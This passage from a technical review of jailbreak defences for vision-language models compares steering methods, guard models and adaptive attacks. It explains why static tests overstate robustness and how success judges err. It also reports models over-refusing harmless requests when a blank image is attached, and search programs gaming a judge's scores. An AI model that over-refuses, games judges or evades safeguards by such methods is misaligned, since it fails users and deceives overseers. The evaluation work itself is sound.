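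Directions computed from two other datasets gave attack success rates within 1.7 points of the original direction's. The original direction also cut the success rate of attacks with mirrored pictures from 67.8 to 9.0 per cent.

The formula suggests that JRS-Rem should work best when the typed request is harmful by itself, because the model would refuse the text alone. It has no clear way to produce a refusal for a harmless-sounding request such as "Serve this to Ana". When Wei's team moved the harmful content from the text into the picture, JRS-Rem still let through 35.3 per cent of the HADES attacks on LLaVA. On two other models, it reduced the share from about 67 per cent to 9.2 and 3.6 per cent. Perhaps the rewritten text was still suspicious enough to trigger refusals, or those models could no longer give a useful answer. The pictures also contained the harmful words in print, so these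 results don't show how JRS-Rem handles harmless text and images that become dangerous together.

Newer models already resist more attacks, so JRS-Rem helps them less. On Qwen3-VL-8B it reduced the HADES rate from 2.4 to 0.9 per cent but also lowered the ScienceQA score from 86.8 to 85.3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the model will face. The ability tests used ordinary questions, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

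### Removing a subspace for each channel

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) remove many directions at once, using one subspace for text and another for images. They tested the method, CARE, on LLaVA-OneVision (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion).

To decide where to intervene, Fu and colleagues disabled different layers and found that attacks succeeded more often without layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision or layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL. These layers were presumably helping the model to refuse, although Fu and colleagues speak of "unsafe channels". In LLaVA-OneVision, the vectors from 500 attacks and 500 ordinary requests were also furthest apart at layer 17. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Disabling the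 feed-forward part raised attack success more, so CARE edits that part's output.

The next step is to find the directions to remove. CARE selects an eighth of the tokens, choosing image tokens by their relation to the text and text tokens by their relation to each other. It then measures how widely the selected vectors spread around their average in attacks and in harmless inputs. If *C*ₐ and *C*ₕ are the covariance matrices that describe the two spreads, CARE looks for the directions *u* with the largest ratio

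*u*ᵀ*C*ₐ*u* ÷ *u*ᵀ*C*ₕ*u*.

Suppose attacks have a variance of 9 horizontally and 4 vertically, and harmless inputs have 9 and 1. The ratios of attack variance to harmless variance are 1 and 4, so CARE removes the vertical direction. Attacks vary more horizontally, but so do harmless inputs, and removing the horizontal direction would damage them. CARE selects the 256 directions with the highest ratios. Because it measures spread around each group's own average, it can overlook a direction in which all attacks differ from harmless inputs by the same amount, which is the kind of difference JRS-Rem uses.

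CARE projects a request's vector away from the text subspace and, separately, from the picture subspace. In each case it adds back part of a typical harmless vector along the removed directions. It then averages the two results, giving more weight to the one with the larger correction. Fu and colleagues describe this weighting as optimal, but the quantity in their proof is linear in the weight and would be minimised by putting all the weight on the smaller correction, so the support for CARE comes from its experiments.

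In the main experiment, CARE cut the success rate of JailBreakV attacks on LLaVA-OneVision from 45.71 to 7.03 per cent, while the best earlier method, SPO-VLM, cut it to 10.37 per cent. On Qwen2.5-VL, CARE cut the rate from 20.00 to 6.55 per cent. In the eight tests with optimised pictures, CARE did best in all eight on LLaVA-OneVision, but an earlier method beat it in three on Qwen2.5-VL.

Fu and colleagues then removed one part of CARE at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the optimised pictures were made to draw toxic replies:

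| Version | LLaVA, JailBreakV | LLaVA, optimised | Qwen, JailBreakV | Qwen, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.03 | 60.38 | 20.00 | 61.11 |
| CARE | 7.03 | 14.78 | 6.55 | 4.60 |
| CARE without the text part | 15.26 | 19.44 | 14.30 | 15.51 |
| CARE without the picture part | 11.83 | 45.71 | 10.71 | 46.13 |
| Random directions | 23.05 | 61.52 | 22.30 | 64.35 |

The undefended LLaVA figure for JailBreakV is 22.03 here but 45.71 in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference. The result for random directions is consistent with the lower figure. Two weak defences scored 25.03 and 32.81 in the main experiment, which is consistent with the higher figure unless they made the model more vulnerable. If 22.03 is right, CARE stopped 68 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, instead of 85 per cent. Its lead over SPO-VLM would be the same either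 way.

Both parts of CARE clearly help. Without the text part, JailBreakV attacks succeeded about twice as often, and without the picture part, optimised pictures regained most of their effectiveness. But this doesn't show that CARE assesses the text and picture jointly. Two separate filters would give a similar pattern if some attacks came mainly through the text and others mainly through the picture. Removing a part also leaves CARE with fewer directions, so a fairer test would have given the remaining part twice as many.

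CARE reduces ordinary ability more than JRS-Rem appears to. MM-Vet scores fell by about 6 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 3 per cent on LLaVA-OneVision, though the test used only 100 questions. Adding 500 more varied photographs to the harmless examples recovered 2.4 points on MM-Vet. Refusals of ordinary benchmark questions stayed at or below 2.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests designed to provoke over-refusal rose from 15.1 to 21.9 per cent.

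### Inside the model or around it

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, sort defences by whether they act on the input, the encoder, the whole generative model or the output. The choice largely determines who can use a defence and what it costs:

| Defence | Extra work per request | Needs the weights | Examples it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
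| VLGuard training | None | Yes | About 3,000 image-text pairs, plus ordinary data |
| Text unlearning | None | Yes | Harmful and ordinary text |
| JRS-Rem | Two first passes, without writing an answer | Yes | 100 harmful requests with pictures |
| CARE | One projection step | Yes | Attack pictures from three sources, plus ordinary photographs |
| ECSO | A self-check, and sometimes a description and second answer | No | None |
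| AdaShield, static warning | A longer prompt | No | None |
| JailGuard | Up to eight full answers | No | Inputs for setting its threshold |

Training is the least expensive option for a busy service, because the developer trains the model once and each answer takes no more computation than before. Steering adds little computation to each answer, and a developer can switch it off or replace its directions without retraining. A company that rents a closed model through an interface can use neither and has to rely on external checks or on the model's developer. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can leave out the steering step.

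External checks that need no attack examples are less likely to be biased towards familiar attacks, and they aren't always weaker than steering methods. On Qwen2.5-VL, JailGuard, one such check, let through 9.5 per cent of the JailBreakV attacks, fewer than any of the four earlier steering methods in Fu's comparison. On MM-SafetyBench it let through 20.8 per cent, more than three of those four. CARE did better than JailGuard on both benchmarks.

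All the results for training and steering come from open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and easy to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues say they haven't verified JRS-Rem on larger models. JRS-Rem also doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks, because without an image there is no shift to remove.

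## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Most of the low attack success rates reported for text-and-image defences come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks not adapted to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model.

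The order of moves can decide the result. Suppose the developer of the chatbot that must not say "green" can afford one filter, against either translation or paint mixing. If the attacker has to choose a trick first, the developer installs the matching filter and the attack fails. If the developer has to choose first, the attacker uses the other trick and succeeds. Write *s*(*a*, *d*) for the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. In every such contest,

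max over *a*, min over *d*, of *s*(*a*, *d*) ≤ min over *d*, max over *a*, of *s*(*a*, *d*).

The attacker commits first on the left side, which is 0 in the example, and the defender commits first on the right side, which is 1. A static test is closer to the left side, because the defender can study the collection while building the defence. A product on sale matches the right side, because the defender has committed first.

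*MMJ-Bench*, which measured the large effect of AdaShield's warnings, used fixed sets of attacks. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a similar test as standard for defences of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions. The tester optimises pictures against CLIP without any defence, then checks how well each defence works against them. The paper calls this realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what defence a product adds. That may be true when a defence is new, but this test is a poor basis for claiming that the defence will last.

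### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures and can be made to give the wrong label by tiny changes to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless, so attacks that followed it got stuck, even though pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

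Some of these defences cleaned the picture before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. Because cleaning changes a picture very little, the researchers ran the cleaning step as usual but treated it as leaving the picture unchanged when they computed the gradient. If *g* is the cleaning step and *f* the classifier, they replaced the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* with the gradient of *f* at *g*(*x*). The approximation is rough, but it was good enough over many small steps. One defence that cleaned pictures with a generative model, as BlueSuffix's image purifier does, had a reported accuracy of 46 per cent under attack, which fell to 9 per cent under this one.

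Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its inventors had said that a stronger attack, accounting for many random versions of a picture, was "computationally impossible". Athalye's team carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random versions, and accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero.

The team could not weaken the claims made for the two remaining defences, both of which trained the classifier on attacks. The stronger one generated fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training and kept 47 per cent accuracy. Adding one of the broken defences to this kind of training lowered accuracy. The combination had reached 80 per cent against its inventors' own attack but only 30 per cent against the team's, probably because it had been trained against an attack that was too weak.

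### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini later repeated the exercise for language models with researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.), tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

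No type of defence withstood adaptive attacks. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, the most resistant failed 71 per cent of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

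One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction and compares the two runs. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no information about MELON and 95 per cent of the time with full information. Secrecy therefore helped only a little, which weakens the argument that a test may assume the attacker is unaware of the defence.

Nasr's team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every case. One success among hundreds of people was enough to count, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical tester would do. It is still relevant to public products, which also face many people at once.

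These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on the benchmarks from its original paper and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They also gave the search more information than many real attackers would have, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by the judge model can't explain the results.

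Training on a fixed set of attacks failed here much as it had for image classifiers. Self-play and GPT-Red are closer to the method that withstood attack in 2018, because the attacker keeps changing while the defender trains. None of the 12 defences was a model trained on that scale, so the study doesn't show how well such training works.

### Partial tests of text-and-image defences

All 12 defences were for text. There appears to be no comparable study that designs a strong attack against each of many defences for text and images together. BlueSuffix reports one adapted attack on its own method, and a few other teams have tested parts of the problem.

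Meta attacked its own guard model in 2024. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, used 100 harmful conversations containing pictures and optimised the pixels to make the guard label them safe. The attacker had the guard's weights. The table gives the share of harmful items that the guard called safe, in per cent:

| Change allowed to each pixel value (out of 255) | Guard checks the request | Guard checks the answer |
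|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6 |
| Up to 8 | 70 | 22 |
| Up to 128 | 82 | 27 |
| Any | 82 | 27 |

Checking the answer was much safer, because the picture can't change the words of an answer that is already harmful. Text attacks gave a similar result. Adding a GCG suffix to the user's request raised the guard's errors from 4 to 72 per cent when the guard checked requests, but only from 16 to 30 per cent when it checked answers.

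Chi and colleagues consider these figures a reasonable upper bound, partly because they let the attacker optimise against the actual harmful answer, which a real attacker would not see. A real attacker must also get the target model to comply, preferably with the same picture that fools the guard. But the picture and text attacks ran separately, on different conversations, so an attacker who changed both the picture and the text at once might do better.

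Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, did require one input to fool both the target and the detector. They attacked four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model, one of which, HiddenDetect, also supports images. Their attack extends GCG and minimises

(1 − *λ*) *L*(target) + *λ* *L*(detector),

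where the first loss is low when the target is likely to comply, the second is low when the detector sees nothing wrong, and *λ* sets the balance. The measure of success is the product of the jailbreak success rate and the share of attacks that the detector misses. Against HiddenDetect on Llama 2, 81 per cent of attacks jailbroke the model and the detector missed 96 per cent, which gives 0.81 × 0.96, or 78 per cent. The average for the four detectors was 60 per cent on Llama 2 and 88 per cent on Vicuna.

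The same team's detector, MTK, kept the figure to 17 and 13 per cent. MTK compares a prompt with stored examples at every layer of the model and records how the nearest harmless examples rank by distance. Ranks have no gradient, so the attack had to optimise a substitute for MTK's score. The 2018 defences often looked strong for the same reason. MTK may be better than its rivals, but someone other than its inventors should attack it, preferably with a method that doesn't need gradients. The adaptive attacks changed only text, so they don't show how well HiddenDetect or MTK would detect an adaptive image attack.

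*PolyJailbreak* (2025) reports that AdaShield and ECSO resisted its cross-modal attack better than a text-only defence did on most targets. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), Cui, Pang and colleagues trained an attacker model that rewrites its own strategy as it learns, and they report that it remains effective under "representative defenses". Until someone runs a broad adaptive test, the low attack success rates against text-and-image defences are best read as results against known attacks.

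### Raising the cost of an attack

A defender might reply that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Real attackers pay for their queries, lose their accounts when a provider notices them, and often give up. A defence that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive could prevent most harm even if it can still be broken.

Researchers who run adaptive tests reject computing time as a measure of robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr's team say that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure in the way that good encryption is. But they accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

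Bans make the defender's reply stronger. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance that an account succeeds before the provider bans it is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *b* − *pb*).

Suppose *b* is 5 per cent and *p* is 1 per cent. An account then succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, so the attacker needs about six accounts on average. If a defence reduces *p* to 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 51 accounts. Without bans, the same defence would only raise the average from 100 attempts to 1,000, which a program could make overnight.

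The calculation assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures, but adaptive attackers do. An attacker who has the weights of the target, or of a similar model, can also develop the attack on their own hardware, where no one can ban them, and use an account only for the final attempt. A successful attack can then be published, and others can reuse it with almost no effort. Making attacks harder may be enough protection against people who want a chatbot to be rude, but not where a single success could be disastrous.

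To support the reply, a study would have to measure how attackers' success rate grows with the number of queries, with and without the defence, when they see only what a customer sees. Providers would have to disclose how many attempts attackers make before a ban and how quickly they return with new accounts. Someone would also need to check how long a published attack keeps working for people who copy it. Nasr's team did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results can't show whether the reply is right.

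### False alarms when attacks are rare

A chatbot that refused every request would withstand any adaptive attack, so a test must also count the harmless requests that a defence blocks. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are correct is

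95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent,

or about one in 106. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to 0.99 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.7 per cent, so a developer in this position gains far more by reducing false alarms.

Test sets can hide how often a guard model's alarms would be false in everyday use, because they contain so many harmful items. In Meta's test, 96.1 per cent of the answers that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged were harmful. The guard caught 91.6 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless ones, which implies that about 30 per cent of the answers in the test were harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, the same error rates would mean that about 1 in 176 flagged answers was harmful. The true figure could be better, since the harmless items in a safety test may be harder to classify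 than everyday conversation.

False alarms also limit the use of bans. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm. A provider could wait for five alarms before banning a user, which would happen to only about 0.3 per cent of such users if the errors were independent. But the errors usually aren't independent, and a nurse who often asks about overdoses may trigger the detector repeatedly.

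Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. They first set each detector's threshold to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary requests. SelfDefend then flagged 55 per cent of the alarming-sounding requests, and HSF flagged 32 per cent. Three of the seven existing detectors flagged 6 per cent or fewer, so the problem is avoidable. But a detector's false alarm rate on everyday questions doesn't predict its rate for users such as nurses and shopkeepers, who may have harmless reasons to use alarming words.

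### Over-refusal when a picture is attached

A model may refuse too much even before anyone adds a defence. In September 2026 a different team, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent harmless requests to four commercial models, first as text and then with a blank white image. The wording stayed the same, and the image contained no information. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, for text alone and then with the image:

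| Model | Neutral requests | Harmless but sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

A blank image had made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer harmful requests. On three of these newer models, it made refusals of sensitive but harmless requests about three to five times as common. The models may have learnt to treat an attachment as a sign of risk, though the experiment can't show how they learnt it. The image also cut the success rate of a matching set of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points.

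Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction itself raised refusals from 14 to 47 per cent. Each figure in the table comes from 100 requests, and the sensitive ones covered only deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 300 requests from ten categories, and report that the first sample had understated the increase. Three open models showed no such increase, while Qwen3-VL-8B showed one of about 30 points.

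It is harder to say which refusals are mistakes when the picture is meaningful. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images containing a printed harmful instruction. Refusal rates ranged from 2.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 70.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. The researchers wanted a model to describe the image, warn about its content and avoid spreading harmful details. GPT-5 did this only 2.2 per cent of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 Nano, did it 12.9 per cent of the time. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that a model had ignored the danger. Refusals were less common in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), where nine of ten models refused fewer than 26 per cent of harmless questions accompanied by harmful images.

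### What a fair test includes

To test a guard for the school canteen, where Ana must not have peanuts and Ben must not have shellfish, the developer would first freeze the guard and its threshold, then give testers a full description and, if possible, the code. The testers would include both people and programs, and some would have no stake in the guard's success. They could change the text, the picture or both. An attack would count only if the same input got past the guard and led the assistant to approve a dangerous meal.

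The testers would report success at several budgets, such as 10, 1,000 and 100,000 queries, so that readers could find the figure relevant to casual or determined attackers. They would also report how many dangerous meals got through by at least one method. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each item, because two attacks that each work on a different half of the items have success rates of only 50 per cent each but together succeed on every item.

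The harmless requests would go through the same guard at the same threshold. They would include Ana's prawn salad and Ben's peanut bar, ordinary orders with and without pictures, and awkward questions such as which meals contain peanuts. The developer would estimate how often dangerous requests occur in the real canteen and use that to work out how many alarms staff would have to check for each correct one. If the developer changed the guard to stop an attack or reduce false alarms, the testers would have to adapt their attacks to the new version, because repeating the earlier ones would only be a static test.

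## What counts as a successful attack

In the canteen test, success was easy to define because the assistant either approved a dangerous meal or didn't. Most red teaming produces written answers, and researchers have used "success" to mean any of four things:

1. The model did not refuse.
2. Its answer contained forbidden content.
3. That content was correct and usable.
4. It gave the user help beyond what is freely available.

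Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot never to give out recipes, and a user tries to get the recipe for its rye loaf. Five possible answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Not refused | Forbidden content | Correct and usable | Beyond what is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't share recipes." | No | No | No | No |
| "Of course! Our rye loaf is a real favourite." | Yes | No | No | No |
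| A rye recipe with a cup of salt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A good rye recipe found in many cookbooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bakery's own unpublished recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attack that drew each of these answers once would have a success rate of 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent, depending on how success is defined.

A baker who wants to know whether the chatbot follows its instructions needs the second definition. Someone estimating how much damage a jailbreak could do needs the third or fourth. The fourth is the hardest to measure because it depends on what users could have done without the model. To measure it, the baker could give the chatbot to one group of amateurs and a search engine to another, then compare their loaves. Correctness also matters more for some harms than others; an insult, for example, can hurt without containing any facts.

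### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a success. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it would count "Of course! Our rye loaf is a real favourite" as a success even though the reply contains no recipe. It can also mistake a successful attack for a refusal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of 37 refusal phrases that includes "never" and "is not", so a complete recipe that warned the baker never to open the oven early would count as a refusal.

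A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it tends to miss harms that its training did not cover. Wan and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on 1,040 answers, 48 of which a human annotator had counted as successful attacks. The classifier flagged three answers but none of the 48, because most of the harmful instructions contained no toxic language.

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for judging answers. It can apply a rule that no classifier has learnt, but its verdict depends on how the instructions are worded, and an answer that only looks compliant may mislead it. A model with strict safety training may also refuse to judge harmful text.

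Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, avoided such refusals by using an "uncensored" model. Mu compared six published judges on two collections of human-labelled answers, and gave the same underlying model to the five that needed one. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first collection and 95.2 per cent of the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, reached 85.5 per cent on the second collection, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. Only 73 of the 330 answers in that collection were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the labels 77.9 per cent of the time. The inventors of JADES built the first collection, but the second came from the team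 behind a rival judge, which makes JADES's result more convincing.

Human judgement is the usual reference for the other three, but it is slow and expensive, and people can only check what they know about. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether code would work, but accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. People also disagree about what is harmful, as the reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise did.

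### Real help and empty compliance

Two projects in 2024 tried to separate useful answers from those that only avoided a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had tried to reproduce a reported 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 from translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge prompts a model to decide whether the target refused and to rate how specific and convincing its answer was. The score is

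score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) ÷ 2,

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The cheerful remark about the rye loaf would score close to 0. A recipe with a rating of 1 for specific and 0.5 for convincing would score 0.75.

Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers an average of 0.484 higher than people did, the judge from PAIR 0.152 higher, and StrongREJECT 0.012 higher. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.161 lower. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the opposite order from people, at least on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a researcher who relied on it could have worked on improving the wrong attack.

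This is partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. The researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that worked best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. An attacker who disguises a request heavily may therefore get past the refusal but receive a poor answer.

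StrongREJECT does not establish that an answer is correct, since an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. It also cannot measure help beyond what is freely available, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, went further towards checking correctness. They found that answers counted as jailbreaks could contradict the harmful request, go off topic, contain factual errors or make no sense. Their system, BABYBLUE, first uses a classifier and a language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, then tests whether it is coherent and relevant. Depending on the request, it may also run any code in an isolated environment or compare the answer with an expert's. For the rye loaf,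 the expert's answer would be a professional baker's recipe.

Human experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 110 of them harmless. HarmBench's classifier wrongly judged 40 of those 110 harmful, while BABYBLUE wrongly judged 11 harmful. The two missed similar numbers of harmful answers, 20 and 22 respectively. Half of the 200 answers came from BABYBLUE's own dataset, so the comparison may favour it. On that dataset, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna 7B was 74 per cent with AdvBench's evaluator, 50 per cent with HarmBench's and 28 per cent with BABYBLUE's stricter standard. Checks of this kind take a lot of work to extend, because experts must write reference answers for each new subject.

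### Eight judges, the same answers

The later review by Wan and colleagues suggests that researchers still often let the judge define success. In June 2025 they searched major venues in AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, and selected 76 papers on red teaming language models or agents. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed one from earlier work or left the decision to an existing model. To judge success, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used human annotation. Some used several of these methods.

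To find out how much this choice matters, the researchers sent 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with each of two attacks. One was GCG. The other, refusal-direction ablation, edits a model to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. Eight judges taken from the reviewed papers then scored the same 2,080 answers. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers to GCG without seeing the judges' verdicts. The table gives GCG's success rates in per cent, followed by each judge's errors measured against those labels:

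| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Keyword match | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale with criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 |
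| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled as successes.

A judge's total can also be right only because its errors cancel out. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, the same number as the annotator, but a third of them were answers the annotator had not counted. Its total also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent. The cutoff mattered much less for the 0–10 judge, whose scores were mostly close to 0 or 10.

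The HarmBench classifier found Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation found the opposite. Human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed many successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly those that produced fake news and similar misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which evaluates only the answer, flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The difference found by the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the reversal is a reason to be cautious about judges and is only weak evidence about the models themselves.

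Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. Refusal-direction ablation scored far above GCG under all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Because the labels came from a single annotator, Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference, not as the truth. The labelling rule varied with the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counted as a success even if the steps would not work, whereas fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm. The experiment tested two open models on English requests from one collection, using a short version of GCG that seldom succeeded. GPT-4o was the only prompted judge, and its four sets of instructions differed in several ways at once. The review left out multimodal models and may have missed preprints, industry reports and papers that use the term "jailbreaking"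 instead of "red teaming".

### Attacks that fool the judge

A judge's errors become more serious when an automated attacker searches for inputs that the judge will accept. Suppose the bakery's judge gives high scores to any answer with weights in grams and an oven temperature. An attacker trained on those scores would learn to draw out detailed recipes, even if the bread would be inedible. Hong's attacker seems to have learnt something similar, as it provoked silly replies that a classifier labelled toxic. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacker that earned high scores through repetition, but those scores were not meaningful evidence about the defence.

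The same thing happens outside red teaming. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that used a judge model's scores to improve a prompt. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the program changed the prompt to open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose although the passage added no meaning.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes two ways attacks can exploit a judge. Some use the judge's score directly to improve the attack. Others, such as Best-of-N, generate a large number of answers and keep one that the judge counts as a success. Among so many answers, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will probably count a harmless one as a success. In a test on the small model Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

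The title comes from the finding that four judges performed little better than chance on average. However, the researchers had kept only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already classed as harmful. This removed most obvious refusals, so the finding applies only to doubtful answers.

Using a different judge for the final score reduces the problem. Suppose a search produces 1,000 answers, of which 10 are real successes, and its judge accepts 90 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures. It accepts about 9 real successes and 20 false ones, so 31 per cent of the accepted answers are real successes. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would keep about 8 of the real successes and fewer than one of the false ones, raising the share to 95 per cent. Running the first judge again would help much less, because it would probably repeat its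 mistakes.

*REPRO* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own results. A single model, Qwen3-8B, guided the search, stopped it when an attack seemed to work, and produced the reported success rate of 100 per cent. Rescoring a sample of the accepted answers with a stricter rubric uncovered no false successes, but the sample covered only 5 of the 36 targets. The paper recommends adding human labels and a judge that plays no part in the search.

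Using the same model as attacker and judge does not always inflate the results. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used Claude Haiku as attacker, target and judge, then had GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the attempts again. The two judges agreed on whether there was harm in 92.1 per cent of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 labelled an attempt harmful that Haiku had labelled harmless. One would expect the opposite if Haiku were biased towards its own attacks.

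Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. People therefore need to check a sample of the final results. The sample should include some answers that the search judge rejected, because a second judge that sees only accepted answers can't find successful attacks that the first one missed.

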